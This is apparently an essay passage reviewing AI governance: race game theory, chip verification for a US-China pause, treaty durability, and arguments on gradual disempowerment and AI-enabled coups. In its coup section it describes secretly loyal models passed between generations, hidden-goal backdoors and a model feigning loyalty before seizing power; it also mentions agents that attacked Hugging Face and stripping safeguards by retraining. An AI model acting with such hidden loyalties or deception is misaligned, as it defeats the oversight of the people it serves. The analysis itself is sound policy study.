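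Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the arguments of people who want to race. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That prospect would give a nuclear-armed rival reason to attack the project before it is finished. A machine that could defeat a superpower's army would also be an extreme danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could probably overthrow their own government. A state that cares most about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects others to.

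This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race for military supremacy. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage, because a country could then reasonably want to stay ahead without expecting total victory or a pre-emptive attack. Katzke and Futerman also thought a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but by 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence were selling earlier versions of the same technology to the public.

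Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a loss of control would have to be for a state to pause out of self-interest. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has none. The table shows how large the harm from losing control must be, at minimum, for a state to pause, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The figures come from their formulas and assume that the loser gets nothing, except where noted.

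| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Two equal states, and the loser still gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Two equal states, with twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | at any cost | 1.0 |
| Follower with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two equal states will therefore race if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the benefit of winning. If the harm is more than 8.9 times the benefit, each will pause whatever the other does. Between these levels they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it expects the other to, so diplomacy can determine whether they race or pause.

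A pause is harder to agree on when one state is ahead. If losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, the leader in the table pauses and the follower races to overtake it. This seems bad for a deal with China, which is behind, but it depends on Roussel and colleagues' assumption that the leader is still likely to win after both sides pause. Plan A would give China a tie instead of a probable defeat, because its ceiling rises equally for both countries. The Project gives this as one reason why China might accept. Washington would be harder to persuade, because it would have to give up its lead as well as slow down.

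Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These suggest growing concern. But founding a safety institute is a very small sacrifice compared with giving up a chance at superintelligence, so we can learn little from this evidence about whether any government is close to the levels in the table.

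They also treat the race as a single decision, although real rivals can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race, and if it is high, they keep pace with safety research without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

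Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, because a company that waits for it loses less. Alignment work may therefore also help the diplomats. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide its new AI models for a while before releasing them can build a larger lead before its rival notices, and so has more reason to cheat.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that governments would behave like the players in any of these models. Politicians who did not believe in superintelligence would see no reason for a deal with China, and those who did would probably take over the AI companies, which Plan A leaves in private hands. The United States has the legal powers to do this, and the reader thought the simplest and most drastic proposal might win in an election. A takeover would not rule out a treaty, and might make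 one easier to enforce, but the result would be quite different from Plan A.

### Diplomacy in November 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than either plan requires. On 9 November 2026, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

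Scher and colleagues put measures like shared alerts in their early stages, which aim to build confidence. But their stages begin with the United States and China, which both stayed away from Paris. The incident hotline that the White House has arranged with China is a smaller step than the Paris Call, but it is closer to what either plan needs.

On 23 November, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A framework open to every country would give the rest of the world more of a voice than either plan does. But it would take longer to negotiate, which is why Scher and colleagues leave the main decisions to so few governments. Even if the UN's members met the deadline, they would finish in November 2027, five months after AI automates nearly all white-collar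 work in the AI Futures Project's model.

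## Verification, and what wears an agreement out

Neither government would slow down on trust alone, so both plans depend on each side being able to check the other. For AI, this mostly means accounting for chips. A government can cheat by misusing chips the inspectors know about or by using chips hidden from them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheating government will exploit whichever check is weakest. Flawless monitoring of known data centres is therefore worth little if a government can easily hide another one.

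### Following the chips

The easiest step is to control new chips, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three companies produce that memory. Inspectors at these companies, and at China's chipmakers, could record each AI chip and follow it to its destination. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, governments could stop production there. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is not yet feasible, because it would be too large and complex.

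American export controls are a much weaker version of this, and chips still get past them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip). The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. According to a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD (2026), chips have also reached Chinese companies through their subsidiaries abroad. The US Commerce Department is letting companies that bought controlled equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice. Under a treaty, China would have to help with the tracking, which means giving up chips that its companies obtained despite the controls.

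Finding the chips that people already own is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public information is enough to trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but researchers searching for large data centres could place only 15 per cent in a particular building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more work.

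Satellites can find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 has the kind of cooling that hospitals and supermarkets use, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A program that looks for data centres in images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. The public map in Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 large sites by August 2026. Images can also help check companies' claims. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements about sites in Ajman and Memphis with the images and found inconsistencies.

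Governments would then move the chips they have found to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Gathering the chips in a few places would also let inspectors cut off a site's power if they cannot tell what it is being used for.

### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing without stealing the owner's models or data. Baker and colleagues describe how this could work. A company declares the code, data and resulting model for each job. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the job on their own chips and compare the results. Power sensors show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips have done, and network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips. The chips could also keep signed records of everything they run.

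Records made by the chips themselves would reveal the most, but today's chips are probably not secure enough for rivals to trust them. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, on Baker and colleagues' figures. External devices are more practical because engineers can attach them to existing hardware. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping a data centre's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the site. Tapping the traffic inside is harder because there is far more of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record what enters and leaves a cluster even if neither side trusts the other's processors, but the method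 cannot find undeclared chips.

How long verification would take to set up depends on the method. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to be ready in one or two years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Ansari rated 20 methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. The table is based on Ansari's ratings and Baker and colleagues' assessment.

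| Task | Usable in 2026 | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Control new chips | Export controls, monitoring of factories | A registry that follows every chip |
| Find existing chips | Satellite images, sales records, power data | Reliable detection of sites below 10 megawatts |
| Check declared data centres | On-site inspections, billing records, rough sorting of AI training from other work | Secure taps and sensors, meters in chips, proof of how a company trained a model |
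| Learn from people | Interviews, whistleblower programmes, intelligence agencies | Better protection for whistleblowers from their own governments |

Human sources are the most readily available check, and they can expose hidden sites and false declarations. They work best when a violation involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. Suppose each of 287 people has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a violation in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. A government would choose those 20 carefully, which would lower the chance further, and 20 people might be enough for a secret project as AI systems take over more of the research.

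Intelligence agencies do not need the other side's permission to monitor compliance, but they may not be ready to do it. IFP, another Washington think tank, recommends that they develop their own means of monitoring AI compute.

### The chips nobody finds

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and customer records would lead to many of the others. In the worst case, where a dishonest government gathers the missing 1.5 per cent into one secret project, the group calculates that the government would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

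The public evidence is less reassuring than the 98.5 per cent figure. A million missing chips out of 20.2 million is about 5 per cent, more than three times what the Project allows for. Indictments and news reports account for fewer than half the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. But governments can demand records that outside researchers never see, and a hidden stock that doesn't grow becomes a smaller share of the total as inspected factories produce more. In Plan A, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. A hidden million would then be half a per cent of the total, as long as nobody had added to it.

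Even 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 of today's chips. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in about an hour. The highest limit among the several proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared was 10²⁷, which the hidden chips could reach in less than six weeks.

The Project argues that such an effort would be slow, not that it would be small. A rough calculation makes the decade plausible. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The world's declared chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to one, so they could support research about eight times as fast. If an intelligence explosion would take 15 months with all the declared chips, it would take ten years with the hidden ones.

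In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo turns this into a reply to sceptics. He argues that anyone who thinks a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should also think the large companies could do it in a few months, and should be even more alarmed about the present race. This is a good reason to prefer a deal to a race, but it does not make the deal safe. During a pause the declared projects stop advancing, so a hidden one only has to succeed before someone finds it. Plan A handles this risk somewhat better than a halt, because the rest of the world would have AI systems at the level of top experts to help it search and defend itself.

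### How better methods wear out a limit

A limit on compute works only while a dangerous system needs more compute than the limit allows. If better methods cut that amount to a third each year, a limit loses a factor of 100 after *t* years, where

3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

A project that once needed 10,000 H100-equivalents and a building identifiable in satellite images would then fit in a container. Faster chips would shrink the hardware further.

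The threefold rate, which Scher and colleagues used for their treaty, applies to a time before AI systems did much AI research. Progress has probably sped up since then, although the acceleration Amodei described in 2026 includes gains from extra chips as well as better methods. The current rate could be five or even ten times a year. A limit would lose its factor of 100 in 2.9 years at five times a year, and in two years at ten times a year.

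A halt would slow this progress, so a limit would last proportionally longer. The table shows how long a limit takes to weaken by a factor of 100.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed, without a halt | Halt has no effect | Halt prevents half of progress | Halt prevents nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 13 years | 66 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 42 years |
| 5 times | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 29 years |
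| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

Nobody has tried a halt, so the right column is a matter of judgement. Researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments, and without large training runs they could not confirm that methods that work on small models also work on big ones. If the treaty also banned the research, most of the field would presumably find other work. But people could still run small experiments on ordinary computers, and existing AI models could suggest ideas and write the code. A halt that prevents half of progress seems achievable, but preventing nine-tenths for decades would require close supervision of researchers as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying limits on research, including ways to detect secret projects.

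Ansari describes other ways around a limit. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model spend longer on each question, and neither adds much to the compute that counts toward a training limit. They can also spread training across computers on different continents, which companies have done over the ordinary internet for models with up to 10 billion parameters. In one project the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with them.

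### From data centres to home computers

Governments can restore the margin by lowering the limit whenever methods improve, but each reduction subjects more computers to the limit. At the threefold rate, a training run that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²⁰ after 8.4 years. A single H100 could do that in just over a day, and a home computer a tenth as fast could do it in less than two weeks.

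Progress may stop well before then, since nobody knows how little compute a dangerous system needs. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physical limits don't guarantee that the minimum is comfortably high.

Baker and colleagues restricted their scheme to operations that use thousands of chips for months, partly because covering smaller ones would mean intruding on consumer hardware. A ban on smaller operations might require chips that refuse to run unapproved programs, a register of powerful computers, and searches of homes and universities. Many searches would find nothing, because a site with 100 H100-equivalents uses as much power as an ordinary medium-sized business, and the United States has millions of such businesses. If a test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million innocent buildings, inspectors would have to search 10,000 of them. Ansari cites research suggesting that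 limits low enough to stop small dangerous models would also disrupt much ordinary academic and business computing.

The loss of liberty would include freedom of speech, because a hidden project may lack only an idea for a better method. It could also include privacy of thought. In Plan A, companies develop reliable lie detectors, which would make it much easier to question people about secret projects. Baker and colleagues see the same use for lie detectors but do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them. Astral Codex Ten expects that stopping technical progress completely could require measures that look authoritarian, or a slowdown of the whole economy, and gives this as one reason to finish within a few decades.

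Someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone might accept even this, along with the danger from whoever ran the surveillance. But each time the limit is lowered, inspectors have more places to search and smaller things to find, so surveillance would become less reliable as it became more intrusive. A permanent ban would therefore take away more liberty each year while providing less safety.

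### How long treaties last

The history of other agreements gives some idea of how long a deal on AI might survive.

| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal | From 2016 | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |
| New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired |
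| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Members made it permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then built a bomb |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023; Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Since 1989 | Every country joined, and production of the chemicals has almost ended |

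Astral Codex Ten cites the two shorter agreements as a reason to hurry. A new American president abandoned the Iran nuclear deal even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. New START broke down over the war in Ukraine. Neither agreement ended because of undetected cheating, so better sensors would not have saved them. A 15-year deal on AI would have to survive at least three American presidential elections.

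A deal that collapses could also leave the world in more danger than before. Under Plan A, factories keep making chips, so a race that resumed after several years would be much faster. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that is a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. His remedy, he told 80,000 Hours, is to let each side destroy the other's new computing power. New chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war. The threat might discourage cheating, but it would become harder to carry out as both economies came to depend on the chips.

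The longer-lived treaties adapted. Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical without ratifying a new treaty, and a fund helps poorer countries pay for substitutes. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, nuclear inspectors gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. In 2019 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds a year, so an AI treaty would have to change its limits far more often.

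These treaties also survived violations that an AI ban might not. North Korea's bomb was a serious failure, but most countries still had good reason to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When somebody in eastern China secretly made an ozone-damaging gas in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the atmosphere, production fell, and the ozone layer went on recovering. But if one hidden project can build a superintelligence that nobody controls, there may be no time to correct the failure. Long-lived treaties are therefore encouraging if the goal is to make dangerous AI rare and slow to spread, but much less so if a single violation would defeat the plan.

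### Temporary support or a standing institution

If governance is meant to buy time for alignment research, verification only has to last until that research is done. It can begin with inspectors, satellites and informants, since meters built into new chips might take five and a half to eight years to come into wide use. The compute limit should start well below the level that seems dangerous, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level. If they reduce it threefold a year, each factor of ten in the margin lasts 2.1 years. A hundredfold margin would be enough for an eight-year research programme if the agreement also halved the pace at which methods improve. A plan that waits decades for enhanced humans would also need governments to suppress most research into better methods or keep lowering the limit.

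The institutional view requires an inspectorate that can keep changing its rules, and eventually its purpose. Baker and colleagues judge it "likely unviable" to enforce a fixed limit on compute or capabilities indefinitely. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that people can understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. This makes a permanent institution much more plausible than a permanent ban. The institution also needs technical success, because once a dangerous system can run almost anywhere, people will need a defence that works against it. If that system is a superintelligence, the only adequate defence may be another superintelligence that people can trust.

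## Why aligned AI might still leave people unsafe

On the time-buying view, the worst of the danger is over once researchers solve alignment and people build an obedient superintelligence. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, disagrees because he expects such systems to discover technologies too dangerous for anyone to have. Some other writers expect governments and companies to stop serving people once they no longer need human workers, and others fear that somebody will order obedient machines to seize power.

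### Dangerous discoveries

Nielsen's argument builds on Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom imagined a world where someone could make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government there could close physics departments and confiscate batteries, but the secret would still spread, and some of the people who learned it would destroy cities.

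Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, nor can they reliably solve global problems when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

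Bostrom described four kinds of vulnerability. The table's last column describes what would change if everyone had AI that did what its user wanted and nothing more.

| What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example | With AI that obeys its user |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | More people have the skill to do it |
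| Powerful states gain by causing mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | The incentive remains, and AI helps each state plan |
| Many people each do a little damage that adds up | Global warming several times as severe as the real kind | The incentive remains |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet | AI may find the danger in time |

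The first kind of risk depends mostly on how many people have access to the technology. Suppose one person in a million would use a black-ball technology. If 1,000 people have access to it, the chance that at least one of them will use it is 0.1 per cent. If ten million do, the chance is more than 99.99 per cent. Bostrom thinks that even halving the number of people with such motives would reduce this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows whether a catastrophe would require one such person or thousands.

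Bostrom concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known. He also thinks it can help to "buy a little time" before a dangerous technology arrives, but that this won't solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defence.

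Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applied the hypothesis to superintelligence. He worries about a more extreme kind of black ball, a "recipe for ruin" that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. His argument has four premises:

1. A deep understanding of nature gives people the power to destroy as well as to build. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and also to nuclear weapons.
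2. Superintelligence would greatly speed up discovery, and might find a recipe for ruin that people would otherwise have found centuries later or never.
3. Safeguards on one system do not stop someone else from removing them or building a system without them.
4. Laws and other defences change more slowly than technology.

He concludes that humanity would be in danger even if careful developers aligned all their own systems.

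The third premise has the most evidence. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an open language model for a few hundred dollars, and it then gave far more help with pandemic viruses. Nielsen gives a similar example in *Which Future?* (2026). The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes, left out every virus that infects animals, plants or other eukaryotes. The model is therefore very bad at designing viruses that infect people. But Nielsen thinks anyone could quickly undo this with more training, and gene-therapy companies have a commercial reason to, because they need viruses that can enter human cells.

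He compares alignment to making safe matches. People protect themselves from fire mainly through building codes, materials, alarms and fire brigades. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on such protection and still lost $55 billion to fires.

Nielsen also thinks alignment work can make the danger arrive sooner. His example is a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. Researchers developed it for safety, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped set off a race to build more powerful AI. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it anyway, and concludes that an additional person should almost always work on something else, such as governance or a slowdown.

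This advice doesn't follow from the four premises, and it is easier to dispute than they are. Companies have good reason to pay for the parts of alignment that customers notice, but much less reason to pay for evidence that a future system will stay safe when it is more capable than its makers. OpenAI had a strong commercial incentive to control the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and failed. Kutasov and colleagues, who work on alignment at one of the richest AI companies, still consider aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. So the market doesn't seem to supply enough alignment, although it may supply plenty of the easier kind.

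Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher who works with Nielsen at the Astera Institute, makes the reply that does threaten Nielsen's conclusion. He argues that if one superintelligence comes to dominate the world, whether it is aligned matters more than anything else, because nobody could build a rival that lacked safeguards and the dominant system could refuse to develop black balls. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only a means to safety. He suspects that work on alignment has brought superintelligence closer while making it less likely that a single system will dominate. But if one system did dominate, his third premise would be false and his argument would fail. The argument would survive if several countries and companies had superintelligence.

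### Institutions that no longer need people

A world in which nobody invents a black ball could still go badly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any sudden takeover. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and cooperation.
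2. AI could do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply.
3. Companies and countries that keep people in charge will lose to those that do not.
4. Trouble spreads. A company can use its wealth to influence governments and culture, for example, and then use that influence to become richer.

The conclusion is that these systems could stop serving people even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

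Taxation is an example of how this might happen. Most governments now depend largely on taxes from their citizens, so they benefit when people are educated and productive. They also need most people to pay without coercion. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this dependence was a major reason states became more responsive to their citizens.

As AI takes over work, wages shrink and governments tax the profits of AI companies instead. Educating people no longer brings in much tax revenue. Governments that depend on oil revenue are already in a similar position. They need less from ordinary citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

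People without wages then need an income, so the government starts paying them. Plan A's yearly dividend is a generous version of this. But the payments reverse the old relationship, because people now depend on the government for money and it hardly depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The payments solve the economic problem only if the government remains responsive to people, and it now has less reason to be.

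Strikes also put less pressure on a state when AI does most of the work. Suppose that a state taxes all income at the same rate, and a fifth of its workers go on strike. If wages make up 60 per cent of income, roughly the American share for the past century, the state loses 12 per cent of its revenue, even ignoring the effect on profits. If wages make up 5 per cent, it loses 1 per cent. When AI also does the work of soldiers and police, the state no longer needs to worry that soldiers and police will side with the strikers.

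The vote might not be enough to protect people if governments no longer needed their taxes and labour. Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of oil wealth, which is good evidence that strong institutions can survive when a government has another source of money. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens' taxes and labour, so it is weak evidence about a government that needs neither. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while politicians rely on AI to write and even interpret the laws. They would limit what AI may decide or own, but they call such limits "stopgaps", because countries that gave up the economic benefits could fall behind those that did not.

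Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people who see their influence disappearing will organise to protect it, and that the expectation of superintelligence could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly and with little resistance, but it gives less reason to expect that the resistance would succeed. Strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need people, so opponents would have to act before most of the automation happened.

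*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases in which the AI could distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent personal messages written by Claude and later regretted doing so because the words did not feel like their own.

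In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and the kinds of people who gave ratings may have changed. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more highly than average. An AI can therefore please its users and do what they ask while weakening their control over their own lives. This makes part of the argument more believable, but the study did not measure whether companies or governments need people less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, at least for military AI, before researchers try to detect it.

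These replies make the argument's conclusion less certain, but none of them refutes it. They also suggest that people have some time to protect their influence. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

### Seizing power with obedient machines

Gradual disempowerment needs no villain, but a coup does. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking. Their argument can be put in three premises:

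1. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to help.
2. Advanced AI could replace these people and obey one person or a small group.
3. A few company leaders, heads of state and military officials may control the most capable systems.

They conclude that a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy.

The simplest way for aligned AI to leave people unsafe is for someone to make it openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, a military under pressure buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Robots running the same model will probably all make the same choice about whether to fire on a crowd, whereas soldiers can each decide for themselves.

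The head of an AI company might tell its AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and each model could pass the loyalty on to its successor. Eventually the military would install one of them. Researchers have already built models with a goal that stays hidden until a particular signal appears, though passing such a goal through several generations and past military inspectors would be much harder.

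A small group might keep the best AI for itself. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a leading company could run between one and ten billion copies of its AI by 2030. The group could use these copies to design weapons or break into military systems. It might not need to control the whole army to stage a coup, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces didn't intervene.

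Alignment can increase the danger of a coup. Few people would attempt one with AI that was obviously unreliable, but someone might if it followed orders well. A model that only pretended to be loyal could help with the coup and then take power itself. Alignment would prevent that second takeover, but it would leave the person who gave the orders in charge.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about a Claude model with powerful hacking abilities, argues that as similar abilities spread to other companies and open models, smaller groups will be able to disrupt a government at a critical moment. That would make some coups easier, though replacing a government takes much more than disrupting it. The spread also makes it harder for one group to keep the best AI for itself.

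The best reply is that developers can build AI that refuses to help with coups. Forethought itself recommends this, along with searches for secret loyalties and rules against any one person directing enough military AI to stage a coup. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant suggested never training a version that follows all instructions, so that nobody could steal or misuse it. But obedience also makes an AI easier to correct, and another participant worried that if an AI acted on its own values and those values turned out to be terrible, nobody could change them.

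If developers get this balance right and outsiders can check that they have, the argument fails for the systems the reply covers. But besides a method for making AI do what somebody intends, this requires people to decide which orders the AI should refuse and to stop a powerful leader from removing the restriction.

### The case for putting alignment first

Someone who accepts all three arguments can still think alignment should come first. The most hopeful reason is that aligned AI could help with the other problems, by developing vaccines and other defences against black balls and by checking other models for secret loyalties. Kulveit and colleagues would like people to have AI delegates that represent their interests and work fast enough to keep up with automated companies and governments.

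This reply answers Nielsen wherever a defence is possible and arrives before the attack. He accepts that people have usually solved problems as they arose, and expects this to continue in the short term, but he doubts that they can keep up with a sudden acceleration. Bostrom warns that some technologies may have no adequate defence. The reply is weaker against the other two arguments, because whoever controls the AI decides what it works on. A ruler who benefits from powerless citizens is unlikely to use it to improve elections. Reform still depends on people wanting it, but aligned AI makes it easier for those who do, which is a reason to work on alignment early.

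A loss of control may also be harder to reverse than bad politics. Dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused orders, economies failed or rulers died, but a hostile superintelligence might leave nobody able to regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, an unresponsive government that people can still replace is less serious than a loss of control.

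AI could remove that possibility, though. Soldiers cannot mutiny if machines have replaced them, and Forethought notes that a coup leader could tell AI systems to pursue his goals long into the future. So this reply implies that loss of control is worse than ordinary misrule, but not clearly worse than a tyranny that AI keeps in power. Also, not every loss of direct control is a catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. If that is possible, the two dangers differ even less in severity.

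Participants in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* tried to compare the dangers of AI and human takeovers numerically. One noted that preventing a human takeover could do harm, because a human ruler might end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. If an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it, preventing a human takeover is worthwhile only when the chance that AI would take over instead is below 10 per cent.

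Another participant thought it might well be. Anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust it with enormous power, so a misaligned system would probably keep that power for itself. Human takeovers would therefore succeed mostly where alignment had gone well and an AI takeover was already unlikely. The assumption of a tenth is also doubtful, since the post's author has argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than AI ruling it. The calculation is most useful as a warning to check whether measures against coups make loss of control more likely. Audits, monitoring and better security should reduce both risks.

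The strongest reason to put alignment first is that institutions will need AI that follows instructions. An AI auditor that secretly sides with the model it inspects is worse than useless, as is an AI delegate that misrepresents the person it works for. Nielsen's advice to leave alignment mostly to the market therefore fails, but this argument doesn't refute his claim that alignment is insufficient. A ban doesn't need aligned AI at first, but even its supporters may need AI they can trust once better methods have made the limits on compute ineffective.

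Obedience is not enough to keep people safe, because a reliable AI can serve in an auditor's office or a dictator's army. Someone has to decide whose orders come first before governments put such systems in charge of weapons. Forethought wants rules for this in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

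## Law and institutions in place of shared values

Rules about whose orders come first can help only if AI systems follow orders. Some writers think people could be safe even alongside systems with their own goals. People already live mostly in peace among strangers, companies and foreign countries that do not share their values, because law protects what they own and trade pays better than theft. If the same could be true of AI, institutions could keep people safe even if nobody ever fully solved alignment.

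### Robots as neighbours
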